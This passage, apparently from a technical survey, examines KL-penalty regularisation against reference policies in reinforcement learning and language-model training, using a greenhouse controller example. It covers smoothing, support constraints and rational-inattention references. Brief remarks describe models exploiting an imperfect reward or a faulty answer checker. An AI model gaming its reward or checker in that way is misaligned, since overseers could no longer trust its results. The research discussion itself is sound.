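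In a language model, the steps are tokens. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) observe in *SAGE* that improbable tokens mostly reflect unusual wording or numbers, and that the reasoning may be unchanged. Rephrasing an old argument can therefore incur as large a KL penalty as making a new one.

A plan with low KL divergence from the reference isn't necessarily a good one either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer can earn the reward with the smallest departure from the reference by reasoning as usual and changing only the final answer. The argument counts changed tokens but not the size of each change. Always choosing a token with reference probability 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 10.5 nats over 100 tokens, which is less than the 13.8 nats from always choosing a single one-in-a-million answer.

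### Actions that are seldom needed

An action may be rare only because the situation that calls for it is rare. Suppose a second greenhouse has a controller that shuts the valve 90% of the time when a detector finds gas, and never otherwise. If there is gas in one step in 10,000, the valve closes in 0.009% of all steps, so a reference that ignores the detector gives closing it a KL penalty of 9.32 nats. A reference that conditions on the detector lowers the penalty to 0.11 nats when there is gas and makes it infinite when there isn't, so the agent can close the valve in an emergency but can't shut off the heating at other times.

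Conditioning helps only if the earlier controller responded to the situation. In the first greenhouse, the controller did nothing about leaks, so shutting the valve has zero probability even when the detector finds gas. Conditioning on narrower situations also leaves less data, and a log may well contain no leaks.

An accurate conditional reference can still cause trouble if λ is the same everywhere. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the example of recorded human driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them hesitant or dangerous. A good policy should copy the drivers closely at the light but choose only their best behaviour when merging.

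Singh and colleagues test this in a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded behaviour moves steadily towards the goal in the hallways but wanders in the rooms. Two standard methods that penalise departures from the recorded action probabilities fail. With a strong penalty, the agent copies the wandering and gets stuck in the rooms, and with a weak one it hits the hallway walls. Singh and colleagues' method lets the agent depart by different amounts in different states and succeeds 80% of the time. They also prove, for a general divergence, that if the required departure varies enough between states, even the best single penalty weight may bring little reliable improvement.

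### Relaxing the charge at critical tokens

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, vary the weight of the KL penalty from token to token. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits while writing out its working. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct total and 0 otherwise.

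Before this second stage, the model correctly added two seven-digit numbers 98.9% of the time and two eight-digit numbers 48.8% of the time. When one of the numbers could be shorter, its accuracy was 100% with up to seven digits and 69.0% with up to eight. Many of the failures came from a few "critical tokens", where the model had to copy the extra digit but tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens always made the total wrong.

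The model was also less certain at critical tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues measure certainty as

J = (H_max − H)/H_max,

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and H_max is the largest possible entropy. J is 1 when the model gives one token all the probability and 0 when it finds every token equally likely. For the model trained on seven digits, J was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere.

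The modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by J¹⁵⁰ and has an overall weight of 5. Away from the critical tokens, J is close to 1, so most of the penalty remains. At J = 0.87, the multiplier is about one billionth, so the model can change its behaviour with almost no penalty.

The model trained this way became more accurate at eight-digit addition than one trained with the standard penalty. It also became more likely to make the right choice at critical tokens and stayed that way, while the other model often fell back to its initial probabilities. Over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage, although the error margins were large. An exponent of 10,000 drastically reduced performance.

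Although the model is small and the task simple, the experiment changes only where the KL cost applies, so it is good evidence that a uniform cost can discourage a useful departure from the reference. The method depends on the reference being uncertain at the right moments and, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't address overconfidence. A no-op reference has J = 1 everywhere, so the cost never relaxes. The greenhouse's logged reference has J = 0.92, for which an exponent of 150 would reduce the cost of calling the gardener to about two millionths of its usual value, but the cost of shutting the valve would still be infinite.

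### Rare but correct answers in larger models

Lee and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a model with seven billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the original model's correct solutions to problems from the AIME, an American competition, and in 0.8% after standard training with a KL cost. When they changed the reference to favour tokens at points where the model was unsure how to continue, the figure rose to 3.3%. These figures are rough because they identified the proofs by keywords. They also didn't compare these results with a model trained without a KL cost, so we can't tell how much the KL cost contributed to the proofs' rarity.

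They did compare the accuracy of such a model, averaged over three sets of problems:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| With a KL cost | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| Without a KL cost | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| With a KL cost and the changed reference | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the KL cost raised the reward during training but not the accuracy on the test problems. The differences were small, and single-attempt accuracy on each set of problems often varied by several percentage points between runs. Still, the results do not support the idea that removing the cost is enough to elicit rare solutions.

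A rare answer can vanish even when it earns the same reward as the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to print either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. The KL-optimal policy keeps the two answers at the odds they had under the reference, but almost every run ended up giving only one of them, usually 1, which the reference favoured. When they adjusted the rewards to offset the difference in reference probability, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

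Training can also improve a model less than the formula predicts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that the formula also holds for correct and incorrect answers as groups. If correct answers earn 1 and others earn 0, then with λ = 0.01 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so it is almost always right even if the reference is right only once in a million tries. A KL cost this small should therefore hardly matter. But *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that weights of 0.001 and 0.01 both limited a model's gains in mathematics, compared with a method that retrains the model on its own earlier successes. In coding, the stronger KL cost preserved most of the range of problems the model could solve, but only by sharply limiting its improvement. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports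 that a weight of 0.04 delayed a collapse in training but led to much lower accuracy.

A likely explanation is that a model seldom samples its rare correct answers during training, so the reward has few chances to reinforce them, while the KL cost applies to every sample. In that case, an agent learns a new action only if the reward exceeds λ times the KL divergence the action adds and the agent tries the action often enough to find out that it works.

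Some methods make the KL cost depend on how well the model is doing. *expo* (2026) adjusts its weight to the model's current accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* compares the model with the reference only among correct answers, so it doesn't penalize moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. In its experiments, models learned mathematics and then general conversation. On a scale where 100 means keeping all the mathematical skill and 0 means matching a model trained without a KL cost, this method scored 72, 75 and 46 at three model sizes, while an ordinary KL(u‖p) penalty scored 68, 26 and −340. The new method also learned conversation at least as well as training without a KL cost.

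It requires a reliable way to check answers, though, and a correct answer with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability at the optimum.

### Exclusion as the purpose of the charge

A designer may want to keep the agent away from new actions. Shah and colleagues describe the KL penalty on language models as a way to keep them within the reference's support and prevent them from over-optimising an imperfect reward.

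The case for excluding untried actions begins with the agent's estimates of value, which are least reliable for those actions. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also favours overestimates. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worthless, and the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will average about 2.5. So when an untried action looks very good, error probably accounts for part of its high estimate.

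In problems with many steps, the errors also spread. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, study agents that learn only from recordings. Such an agent typically estimates a state's value from the action that looks best in the next state, so an overestimate in one state raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it. The researchers trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The algorithm estimated large positive values, but the robot's actual returns were negative, and more recordings didn't solve the problem.

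On this view, the agent should not decide whether a new action is worth taking. If shutting the gas valve is a good idea, the owner can test it and add it to the reference. Waiting for the owner may do some harm, but a bad action based on an error may do permanent damage. It is therefore an advantage that the KL cost does not depend on the action's merit, because one based on the agent's own estimate of merit would fail whenever that estimate was wrong.

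*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) supports part of this case. It analyses models trained with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, and proves that staying close to the reference limits how much more often a model can exploit the checker's mistakes. The limit applies to the size of the change, whatever its direction. In the greenhouse, an agent with a KL cost of at most 1 nat can take an action of reference probability 0.0001 at most about 16% of the time. This is useful if the action is disabling the alarm, but it also limits calling the gardener.

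The case for excluding a new action is strongest when nobody knows what it will do and waiting is safe. In the gas leak, however, the owner knows what the valve does, even though the log has no record of its use, and waiting lets the gas build up.

The KL penalty is also a poor measure of how little is known about an action's effects. An action that the reference takes once in 10,000 steps appears about 1,000 times in a log of ten million steps, which is usually plenty for estimating its effects. Its penalty is still 9.21 nats, the same as if it had appeared once in a log of 10,000 steps.

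### Limiting the actions but not their frequency

Kumar and colleagues respond to this problem with a support constraint. The agent may take only actions whose probability in the recorded behaviour is above a threshold, but it may give those actions any probability. They argue that requiring the agent's probabilities to be similar to the recorded ones is too strict. If the recorded behaviour is nearly random, for example, the agent will also act almost randomly, even when the data are good enough to learn a much better policy.

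In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), the support-constrained policy gives each permitted action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/λ), without the factor p(a) that appears in the KL-optimal policy. This policy is KL-optimal when the reference takes all the permitted actions equally often. The table shows how often the greenhouse agent takes an action worth 5 units when the others are worth nothing and λ = 1.

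| Action worth 5 units | KL cost | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Open a vent | 82% | 99% |
| Call the gardener | 1.5% | 99% |
| Shut the gas valve | 0 | 0 |

The experimental evidence for support constraints is mixed. Kumar and colleagues could not enforce the constraint exactly, so they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two sets of samples. They found that MMD computed from only a few samples roughly measures whether one distribution stays within the support of the other. On recordings of simulated robots with mediocre skills, their method did better than the same method with a KL constraint, even after they tuned the KL version by hand. On expert recordings, the KL version did well in some cases.

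Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputed this within months. They tested four divergences on four simulated robots, with five sets of recordings per robot, and tuned every method separately. No divergence was consistently better. They warn that a KL penalty can look worse than it is when run with settings tuned for MMD. They attribute the tie to noise in the recordings, which led the robots into many different states but produced little variety of action within any one state. They expect the distinction to matter more in smaller problems, which would include the greenhouse.

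*BRAC+* (2021) reports that KL generally did better than MMD, and much better when the recordings mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, because MMD there gave only small penalties to actions outside the data. This is evidence against MMD as a stand-in for a support constraint, but not much evidence for or against the constraint itself.

Newer methods enforce the constraint more directly. *ReFORM* and *LASER* (2026) learn a function that turns random inputs into actions like the recorded ones. The agent then chooses inputs from the range the function was trained on. If the function is accurate, the agent takes only actions that the recorded behaviour could have produced, but it can take any of them much more often.

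A support constraint replaces a gradual penalty with a sharp cutoff. Calling the gardener has a reference probability of 0.0001, so a threshold of 0.001 forbids it, while a threshold of 0.00001 allows the agent to do it at every step. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the support constraint as generally considered the least restrictive option for learning from recordings, because there is no reliable way to judge actions outside the support, but the constraint still forbids shutting the gas valve.

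## References fitted to the agent's own average behaviour

So far the designer has fixed the reference, including its zeros, before the agent acts. Economists who study rational inattention, the theory of how people choose when information takes effort to process, instead use the agent's own action distribution, averaged over the situations it meets. This reference changes with the agent's behaviour. If the greenhouse agent calls the gardener whenever there is a leak and never otherwise, and 1% of steps have a leak, the reference probability of calling is 0.01.

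Write μ(x) for how often situation x occurs and π(a|x) for the agent's policy in it. The fitted reference is

p(a) = Σ μ(x)·π(a|x).

### A charge for telling situations apart

For a given policy, no other reference gives a lower average KL cost. To see why, take any other reference q and split log(π/q) into log(π/p) + log(p/q). Averaging over situations and actions gives

average KL(π‖q) = average KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖q).

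The last term is never negative and is zero only if q = p. The term before it is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, also write it as the average divergence from the overall distribution.

The earlier agent, which called the gardener in every leak, had a KL cost of 0.138 nats per step against a reference that called with probability one in a million. Of this, 0.056 is mutual information, and the other 0.082 is KL(p‖q), which arises because the agent calls more often overall than the old reference did. Fitting the reference to the agent's average behaviour removes the KL(p‖q) term.

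When the reference is fitted to the agent's own average behaviour, the KL cost penalises the agent only for varying its actions with the situation. An agent that always waits has a KL cost of zero, and so does one that always opens a vent or always disables the alarm. A fitted reference therefore can't be used to penalise departures from a safe default, because the default becomes whatever the agent usually does.

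A reference fitted to the agent's average behaviour also keeps the KL cost finite when there are finitely many situations. Since p(a) is at least μ(x)·π(a|x), the cost in situation x is at most −log μ(x). For a leak that happens in 1% of steps, the cost is at most 4.61 nats, however unusual the agent's response.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the same cost from the effort of learning. Their decision maker doesn't know the reward of each action and can choose any signal about it, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. They justify this cost partly on the grounds that the reduction is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the decision maker needs to ask. Distinguishing two signals that lead to the same action would add cost without improving the choice, so each action used corresponds to a single signal,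 and the cost of information equals λ times the mutual information between situation and action. The best policy keeps the earlier KL-optimal form, with π(a|x) proportional to p(a)·exp(r(a,x)/λ), where r(a,x) is the reward for action a in situation x, but p now depends on π.

Mutual information can understate how much an agent has to learn. Suppose gas is leaking from one of two pipes, and an installer connected the pipes to the left and right valves at random. To pick the right valve, the agent has to know both which pipe is leaking and how the pipes are connected. The choice of valve is independent of each fact alone, and its mutual information with the two together is log 2, the same as for observing one fair coin toss. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) raises this objection in general form and proposes a cost with a second term for the learning that mutual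 information misses.

### The alternating update

The policy formula needs p, and p needs the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which comes from information theory, finds both by alternating between them:

1. Start with a guess for p.
2. Compute the best policy for that p from the formula above.
3. Replace p by the average of that policy over situations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p stops changing.

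Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, combine steps 2 and 3 into one line:

new p(a) = p(a)·S(a), where S(a) = Σ μ(x)·exp(r(a,x)/λ) / Σ p(b)·exp(r(b,x)/λ).

Each situation x has its own inner sum, which runs over all actions b. We call S(a) the score of action a. An action becomes more common if its score is above 1 and less common if it is below 1.

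If p(a) = 0, the update keeps it at 0, whatever the score. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, describes the update as adding the gain from moving probability towards a to log p(a). For an unused action, log p(a) is −∞, and adding a finite gain does not change it.

Suppose the greenhouse has a leak in 10% of steps, λ = 1, and the rewards are as follows.

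| Action | No leak (90%) | Leak (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Call the gardener | −1 | 3 |
| Shut the gas valve | −2 | 5 |

If the starting reference never shuts the valve, the update settles on a reference that calls 11.1% of the time. The agent then calls in 72% of leaks and in 4% of the other steps. We can then restart the update from this settled reference, changed only to give shutting the valve a probability of one in a million.

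| Updates | p(shut), starting from 0 | p(shut), starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0000049 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.110 |

The agent ends up shutting the valve in 95% of leaks, and its average reward minus cost rises from 0.048 to 0.195 per step. Starting from a much smaller probability of shutting the valve would only have delayed this. A start of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 136 more updates, because the probability grows nearly fivefold per update while it is small. With a fixed reference, by contrast, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would mean a permanent penalty of 230 nats.

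In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) guarantee convergence only when the starting policy gives every action positive probability in every state. If rewards are also bounded, the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates.

That guarantee assumes the agent's estimates of future reward are fixed. In a problem with many steps, the policy also changes which states occur, and therefore changes μ. The best action in one state then depends on the policy in all the others, so the usual method of solving the Bellman equation state by state no longer applies directly. Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid part of the difficulty by averaging over a distribution of states that doesn't depend on the policy, and Tishby and Polani average over all states equally. Neither distribution necessarily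 matches the states the agent visits. If real leaks are rare, a uniform average makes shutting the valve look far more common than it is, which lowers its KL penalty.

### Which zeros belong there

The settled reference that never shuts the valve looks like a solution because its policy obeys the formula and every action it uses has a score of exactly 1, which is all that Matějka and McKay's conditions require. Caplin and colleagues point out that any policy that always takes the same action also meets these conditions. A no-op reference fitted to an agent that always waits would therefore reproduce itself indefinitely.

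Caplin and colleagues add the missing condition. A reference is optimal if and only if every action in use has a score of 1 and every unused action has a score of at most 1. They call the actions in use the consideration set.

The proof begins by putting the best policy for a given p back into the objective, which leaves

λ·Σ μ(x)·log Σ p(b)·exp(r(b,x)/λ).

If we move a small share ε of the probability to action a and shrink the other probabilities in proportion, this expression changes by about ε·λ·(S(a) − 1). A score above 1 therefore means adding the action would improve the expression. The expression is concave in p, so if no small change improves it, a larger change won't either. We only need to test unused actions one at a time, because the score of any mixture of them is the weighted average of their scores.

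In the greenhouse, with waiting and calling in use, the sum in the denominator is 0.930 without a leak and 3.119 with one. The score for shutting the valve is

0.9·exp(−2)/0.930 + 0.1·exp(5)/3.119 = 0.13 + 4.76 = 4.89,

so the zero should go. Once the valve is in the reference, the score for calling the gardener drops to 0.48 and the agent stops calling altogether.

Now suppose that shutting the valve during a leak is worth only 3.2. The score is

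0.9·exp(−2)/0.930 + 0.1·exp(3.2)/3.119 = 0.13 + 0.79 = 0.92,

and the valve should stay out. It would still be the best action in a leak, by 0.2 units. But shutting it when there is no leak costs more than an unnecessary call, and avoiding that mistake takes information that the agent has to pay for. The break-even value is 3.30.

Whether an action passes the test depends on which actions the reference already uses. Against a reference that always waits, the valve worth 3.2 has a score of 2.58 and passes. It fails only once the reference includes the gardener. A pass shows that the current reference is not optimal, but the action that passed may still drop out of the reference later. An exact duplicate of an action in use, such as a second button for the same vent, has a score of 1 and adds nothing.

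An action can pass the test even if its average reward is negative. Calling the gardener at every step would lose 0.6 units per step on average, but calling scores 2.34 against the always-waiting reference because the agent can call mostly when there is a leak. As λ grows and the penalty on information outweighs its benefit, the test approaches a comparison of average rewards.

Caplin and colleagues give an example in which the actions already in use matter more than an action's own merit. Two situations are equally likely and λ = 10. Action a has a reward of 5 in both, b has 6 in the first and 0 in the second, and c has 0 in the first and 15 in the second. The average of exp(r/λ) is higher for a than for b, but the optimal reference contains only b and c. Since c already does well in the second situation, an action that does well in the first helps most. The score of a is 0.990, so it narrowly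 fails to qualify. If its reward were 6 in both situations, its score would be 1.094.

An option can also leave the consideration set as λ falls and return as it falls further. In another of their examples, a consumer chooses between a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. At λ = 30 the consumer chooses only the safe option, and at λ = 20 both kinds. At λ = 2 the consumer never chooses the safe option, but at λ = 1 it returns as a fallback for when all the risky options turn out badly. A designer who prunes the reference at one cost weight and later changes the weight would have to rerun the test.

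### Rare emergencies and unknown rewards

The test doesn't admit every action that would help in an emergency. If leaks happen once in a million steps, and shutting the valve is worth 10 units in a leak and −1 otherwise, its score against an always-waiting reference is 0.39. To be admitted, it would need to be worth about 13.4 units in a leak. Excluding it is reasonable if the agent has to work to discover a leak, but a sensor that trips an alarm makes discovery almost effortless. A reference conditioned on the sensor, like the one in the previous section, would easily admit shutting the valve. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) deals with the same problem by letting λ vary, since clearly organised information takes less effort to use.

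The score provides a criterion, which the KL cost lacks, for choosing which zeros to remove from the reference so that useful new actions are not excluded. It depends on both what an action achieves and what the agent can already do, and it could replace the frequency threshold of a support constraint.

But the score contains r(a,x), the new action's reward in every situation, which the agent can't learn from its own experience if it never takes the action. Matějka and McKay assume a decision maker who knows that all the actions exist and has beliefs about their possible rewards. The greenhouse owner may know enough about gas valves to estimate these rewards. For an action that nobody has tried, the estimates would have to come from a model or an experiment.

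Poor estimates also bias the test towards admission, because the exponential gives overestimates more weight than underestimates. Suppose the estimated reward for shutting the valve has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation τ on each occasion. Over many occasions, the errors multiply the score by exp(τ²/(2λ²)) on average. With τ = λ = 1, the factor is 1.65, which raises the score for the valve worth 3.2 from 0.92 to 1.51, so the test wrongly admits it. At τ = 2, the factor is 7.4. The less anyone knows about an action, the more easily it passes, unless the designer uses cautious estimates. If even a cautious estimate is unavailable, the designer can't compute the score and has to choose any probability for the action without regard to its reward.

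## Smoothing the reference

A designer who can't estimate a new action's value can still give it some probability under the reference. Smoothing is any change to the reference that moves probability to outcomes that had little or none. Some methods replace zeros with positive probabilities, and others only increase probabilities that are already positive.

Suppose the greenhouse log has 10,000 entries, of which 9,700 are waits, 299 are vent openings, and one is a call to the gardener. The log records no use of the gas valve or the alarm switch, so the KL penalty for shutting the valve depends on the smoothing method.

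| Smoothing method | Reference probability of shutting the valve | Price in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ∞ |
| Add 1 to every action's count | 1/10,005 | 9.21 |
| Add ½ to every action's count | 1/20,005 | 9.90 |
| Raise the temperature of the reference | 0 | ∞ |
| Give each unused action 1% of the probability of the used action it most resembles | 0.000001 to 0.0097 | 13.8 to 4.6 |

### Adding to the counts

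The simplest method adds a constant β, the pseudo-count, to the count of every action:

p(a) = ( n(a) + β ) / ( n + Mβ ),

where n(a) is the number of times the log contains action a, n is the length of the log and M is the number of actions. Laplace's rule sets β = 1, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule sets β = ½. As Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, explains, Laplace reached the first by what we would now call Bayesian reasoning. One starts by treating every possible set of probabilities as equally plausible, updates on the data and averages.

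Statisticians use these rules for prediction, and they also need to avoid zeros. If the earlier controller sometimes takes an action that is missing from the log, the KL divergence of its true behaviour from the log's frequencies is infinite. With Laplace's rule, the expected divergence is at most log(1 + (M−1)/(n+1)), where M is the number of possible actions and n is the number of log entries. This also bounds the expected KL cost for an agent that copies the earlier controller exactly. With five actions and 10,000 entries, the bound is 0.0004 nats per step.

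The penalty for an action that never appears in the logged data is log(n/β + M), so it grows logarithmically with the amount of data. The last column below assumes that λ = 1 and that shutting the valve in a leak is worth 10 units more than any other action.

| Entries, none of them a closure | Price, β = 1 | Price, β = ½ | How often the agent shuts the valve in a leak, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 96% |
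| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 2% |

The longer log is better evidence that the earlier controller doesn't shut the valve, but it doesn't show whether shutting the valve would help. If the controller had no rule for shutting it, every extra week of logging raises the KL penalty on that action for its successor without adding any information about gas leaks.

The choice between the two rules matters much less, since halving β never adds more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL cost. The research on β is about prediction and doesn't address how large the KL cost of a new action should be. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) gives about 0.509 as the best constant for predicting the next symbol when there are two possible symbols, and *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) cites a proof that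 Laplace's rule comes within a factor of two of the best possible rate. β would have to be 1,000 to bring the KL cost for the million-entry log back down to 6.91 nats. Letting β grow in proportion to n keeps the KL cost fixed, and amounts to mixing the log's frequencies with a uniform distribution.

The effect of pseudo-counts also depends on how the designer lists the actions. With a million possible commands and only 1,000 log entries, Laplace's rule would give 99.9% of the probability to commands that nobody has used. If 30 of the entries were for opening a vent, the probability of that command would drop from 3% to 0.003%.

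A designer can count separately in each state. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) does this for transitions, adding β to the number of times each symbol followed each other symbol. If the greenhouse log contains ten leaks and the controller waited through all of them, Laplace's rule gives shutting the valve during a leak a probability of 1/15, which makes the KL penalty 2.71 nats. If the log contains no leaks, the probability is 1/5 and the penalty is 1.61 nats, so the penalty for deviating is smallest in the states with the least data.

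Adding to the counts of next states is riskier because it also gives positive probability to impossible transitions, such as a jump straight to the exit of Todorov's maze. If the maze has 100 cells and the log contains 1,000 moves from each, Laplace's rule gives the jump a probability of 1/1,100 from any cell, and so a KL cost of log 1,100, or 7.0 nats. With a state cost of 1 per step, an agent 20 steps from the exit would plan to jump instead of walking, which would make the plan useless.

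### Todorov's small ε

Todorov avoids this problem when converting ordinary MDPs into the linear form. The conversion looks for one reference p and one state cost q in each state such that

q + KL( transition probabilities of action a ‖ p ) = original cost of action a

for every action. It describes each action by the log-ratios log(u/p) for the possible next states, and these have to be finite numbers. Suppose that heating always leads to a warm greenhouse and costs 3 units, and that waiting always leads to a cool one and costs 1. The log-ratio for "cool" under heating is then −∞. Todorov's remedy is to replace the zero with a small ε and rescale, so that the heater occasionally fails.

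With ε = 0.01, the failure contributes 0.0099·log(0.0099/0.885), or −0.044 nats, to the KL cost of heating. With ε = 0.000001, it contributes about −0.00001 nats. The conversion adjusts p and q so that the total cost of heating is exactly 3 in both cases. The reference probability of "warm" changes only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119.

These effects are small because ε is in the controlled dynamics, where it contributes ε·log(ε/p) to the sum, and this term goes to zero with ε. An ε in the reference would instead add a penalty of log(1/ε), which goes to infinity as ε shrinks. So Todorov can choose ε as small as the arithmetic allows, while a designer repairing a reference would want a larger ε.

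The conversion also handles impossible transitions correctly, giving positive reference probability to every next state that at least one action can reach and zero to the rest. A log of past behaviour isn't enough to tell reachable states from unreachable ones, since both may be missing from it.

Smoothing changes the problem slightly. If a failed heater would kill plants worth 10,000 units, then ε = 0.01 adds 99 units to the expected cost of heating. The worse the outcome ε makes possible, the smaller ε has to be. Todorov reports no test of smoothing. In the grid world used to check the conversion, the optimal values closely matched those of the original problem (R² = 0.986), but that grid world had no zeros that needed replacing.

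### Raising the temperature

Raising a reference to temperature T means replacing each p(a) with p(a)^(1/T) and rescaling so that the results sum to one. Zero raised to a positive power is still zero, so shutting the gas valve keeps probability zero at every temperature. Among actions with nonzero probability, the difference between any two KL costs, −log p(a), shrinks by a factor of T. At T = 2, the KL cost of calling the gardener falls from 9.21 nats to 4.76, while that of waiting rises from 0.03 to 0.17.

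If calling the gardener is worth 5 units, the other actions are worth nothing and λ = 1, the agent calls 1.5% of the time at T = 1 and 56% of the time at T = 2. As T grows, the reference approaches a uniform distribution over the three actions in use, and the call rate approaches 99%, which is what a support constraint gives. Raising the temperature therefore moves the penalty from a KL cost towards a support constraint.

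A designer can add pseudo-counts and then raise the temperature. For a log of a million entries with the same proportions, the KL penalty for the valve is 13.8 nats with Laplace's rule alone and 7.1 nats after raising the temperature to T = 2. Language models already give every token some probability, so raising the temperature is enough to lower the penalty for every rare token.

### Spreading probability to similar actions

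Pseudo-counts treat all unused actions alike. A designer who thinks some of them are closer to normal behaviour than others can spread probability by similarity, as in the last row of the first table, but must then define similarity.

Suppose similarity means having similar effects on temperature and humidity. Shutting the gas valve turns off the heating, so it resembles opening a vent and gets 1% of that action's probability, for a penalty of 8.11 nats. Disabling the alarm is harmful but has no effect on the climate, so it resembles waiting, and its penalty is only 4.64 nats. If similarity instead means having a similar purpose, shutting the valve is closest to calling the gardener, and its penalty rises to 13.8 nats.

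A reference can also be smoothed with data from similar situations. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) do this in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* for simple language models that predict each word from the one before. When a word is rare, they average its estimated next-word distribution with those of words that have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning. This consistently improved predictions on Wikipedia text. They also prove that, given n observations of M options and a neighbour whose distribution is within Δ nats, a suitable average has an expected error of at most about the smaller of (M−1)/(2n) and Δ.

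For ten recorded leaks and five actions, the first of these is 0.2 nats, so another greenhouse's log is sure to improve the bound only if its controller behaves within 0.2 nats of this one. The second greenhouse's controller shuts the valve in 90% of leaks. If it waits in the other 10%, it is log 10, or 2.30 nats, away from a controller that always waits, which is far over the limit. Yet giving it a weight of 10% in the reference for leaks would make the KL cost of shutting the valve 2.41 nats, which is the repair the owner needs. Neighbours that are good for prediction behave as the old controller did, so they are unlikely to supply an action that it never took.

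### Heavier tails

For a continuous action such as a heater setting, a reference with no zeros may still give large departures a very high KL cost. How fast the cost grows with distance depends on the reference's tails. The table compares three references with a scale of 1, for an agent whose settings vary very little. The Laplace density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, while the Cauchy density falls off only as the inverse square of the distance.

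| Distance from the centre | Extra cost, normal | Extra cost, Laplace | Extra cost, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 9.2 |

Heavier tails also reduce the effect of a reference that is too narrow. Making the scale ten times smaller multiplies the normal cost by 100 and the Laplace cost by 10, but adds at most 4.6 nats to the Cauchy cost.

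### Learned references that are too sure of themselves

Learned references can become far too narrow. In the study by Rudner and colleagues described earlier, the variance in states far from the expert recordings collapsed as training went on. This happened because training chooses the mean and variance that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, and that objective doesn't include states missing from the recordings.

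A small variance disrupts learning because of its effect on gradients, the slopes that training follows to adjust the agent. The reference adds a slope of λ(a − μ)/σ², where a is the agent's action and μ and σ² are the reference's mean and variance. As σ² goes to zero, this slope grows without limit and drowns out the slope of the reward. For an action 0.1 away from the mean:

| Reference variance | KL cost of the shift, in nats | Slope from the reference |
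|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 10λ |
| 0.005 | 1 | 20λ |
| 0.001 | 5 | 100λ |

Rudner and colleagues tested these three variances on simulated walking robots. They fixed the reference's mean at a policy that reached 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. As it shrank, the KL costs and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and learning slowed or failed. They also tried variances below 0.001, but the arithmetic overflowed. Since the mean was the same throughout, the narrowness of the reference must have caused these problems.

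They then tried several ways of keeping the variance up. Rewarding the network for randomness helped somewhat, but the variance was still highest near the recordings, with odd patches of high variance elsewhere. Penalising large network weights didn't correct this pattern either, and strong penalties made the network fit the experts' own variability badly. An ensemble of several networks only partly prevented the collapse. Replacing the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution gave a slight gain over an agent with no reference on one walking robot, but the agent learned nothing useful in the two tasks with the simulated hand. The Laplace reference also became narrower away from the recordings, and its heavier tails did not make up for this.

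### Why a variance floor isn't enough

Rudner and colleagues accept that setting a minimum on the reference's variance would stop the KL cost from growing without bound, but argue that the cost would still pull the agent towards unreliable actions. In a state unlike any in the recordings, the reference's mean is a guess. With the variance at its minimum, the KL cost pulls the agent towards that guess at least as strongly as it pulls towards the experts' actions in familiar states. For the agent to learn usefully, the variance needs to rise with distance from the data.

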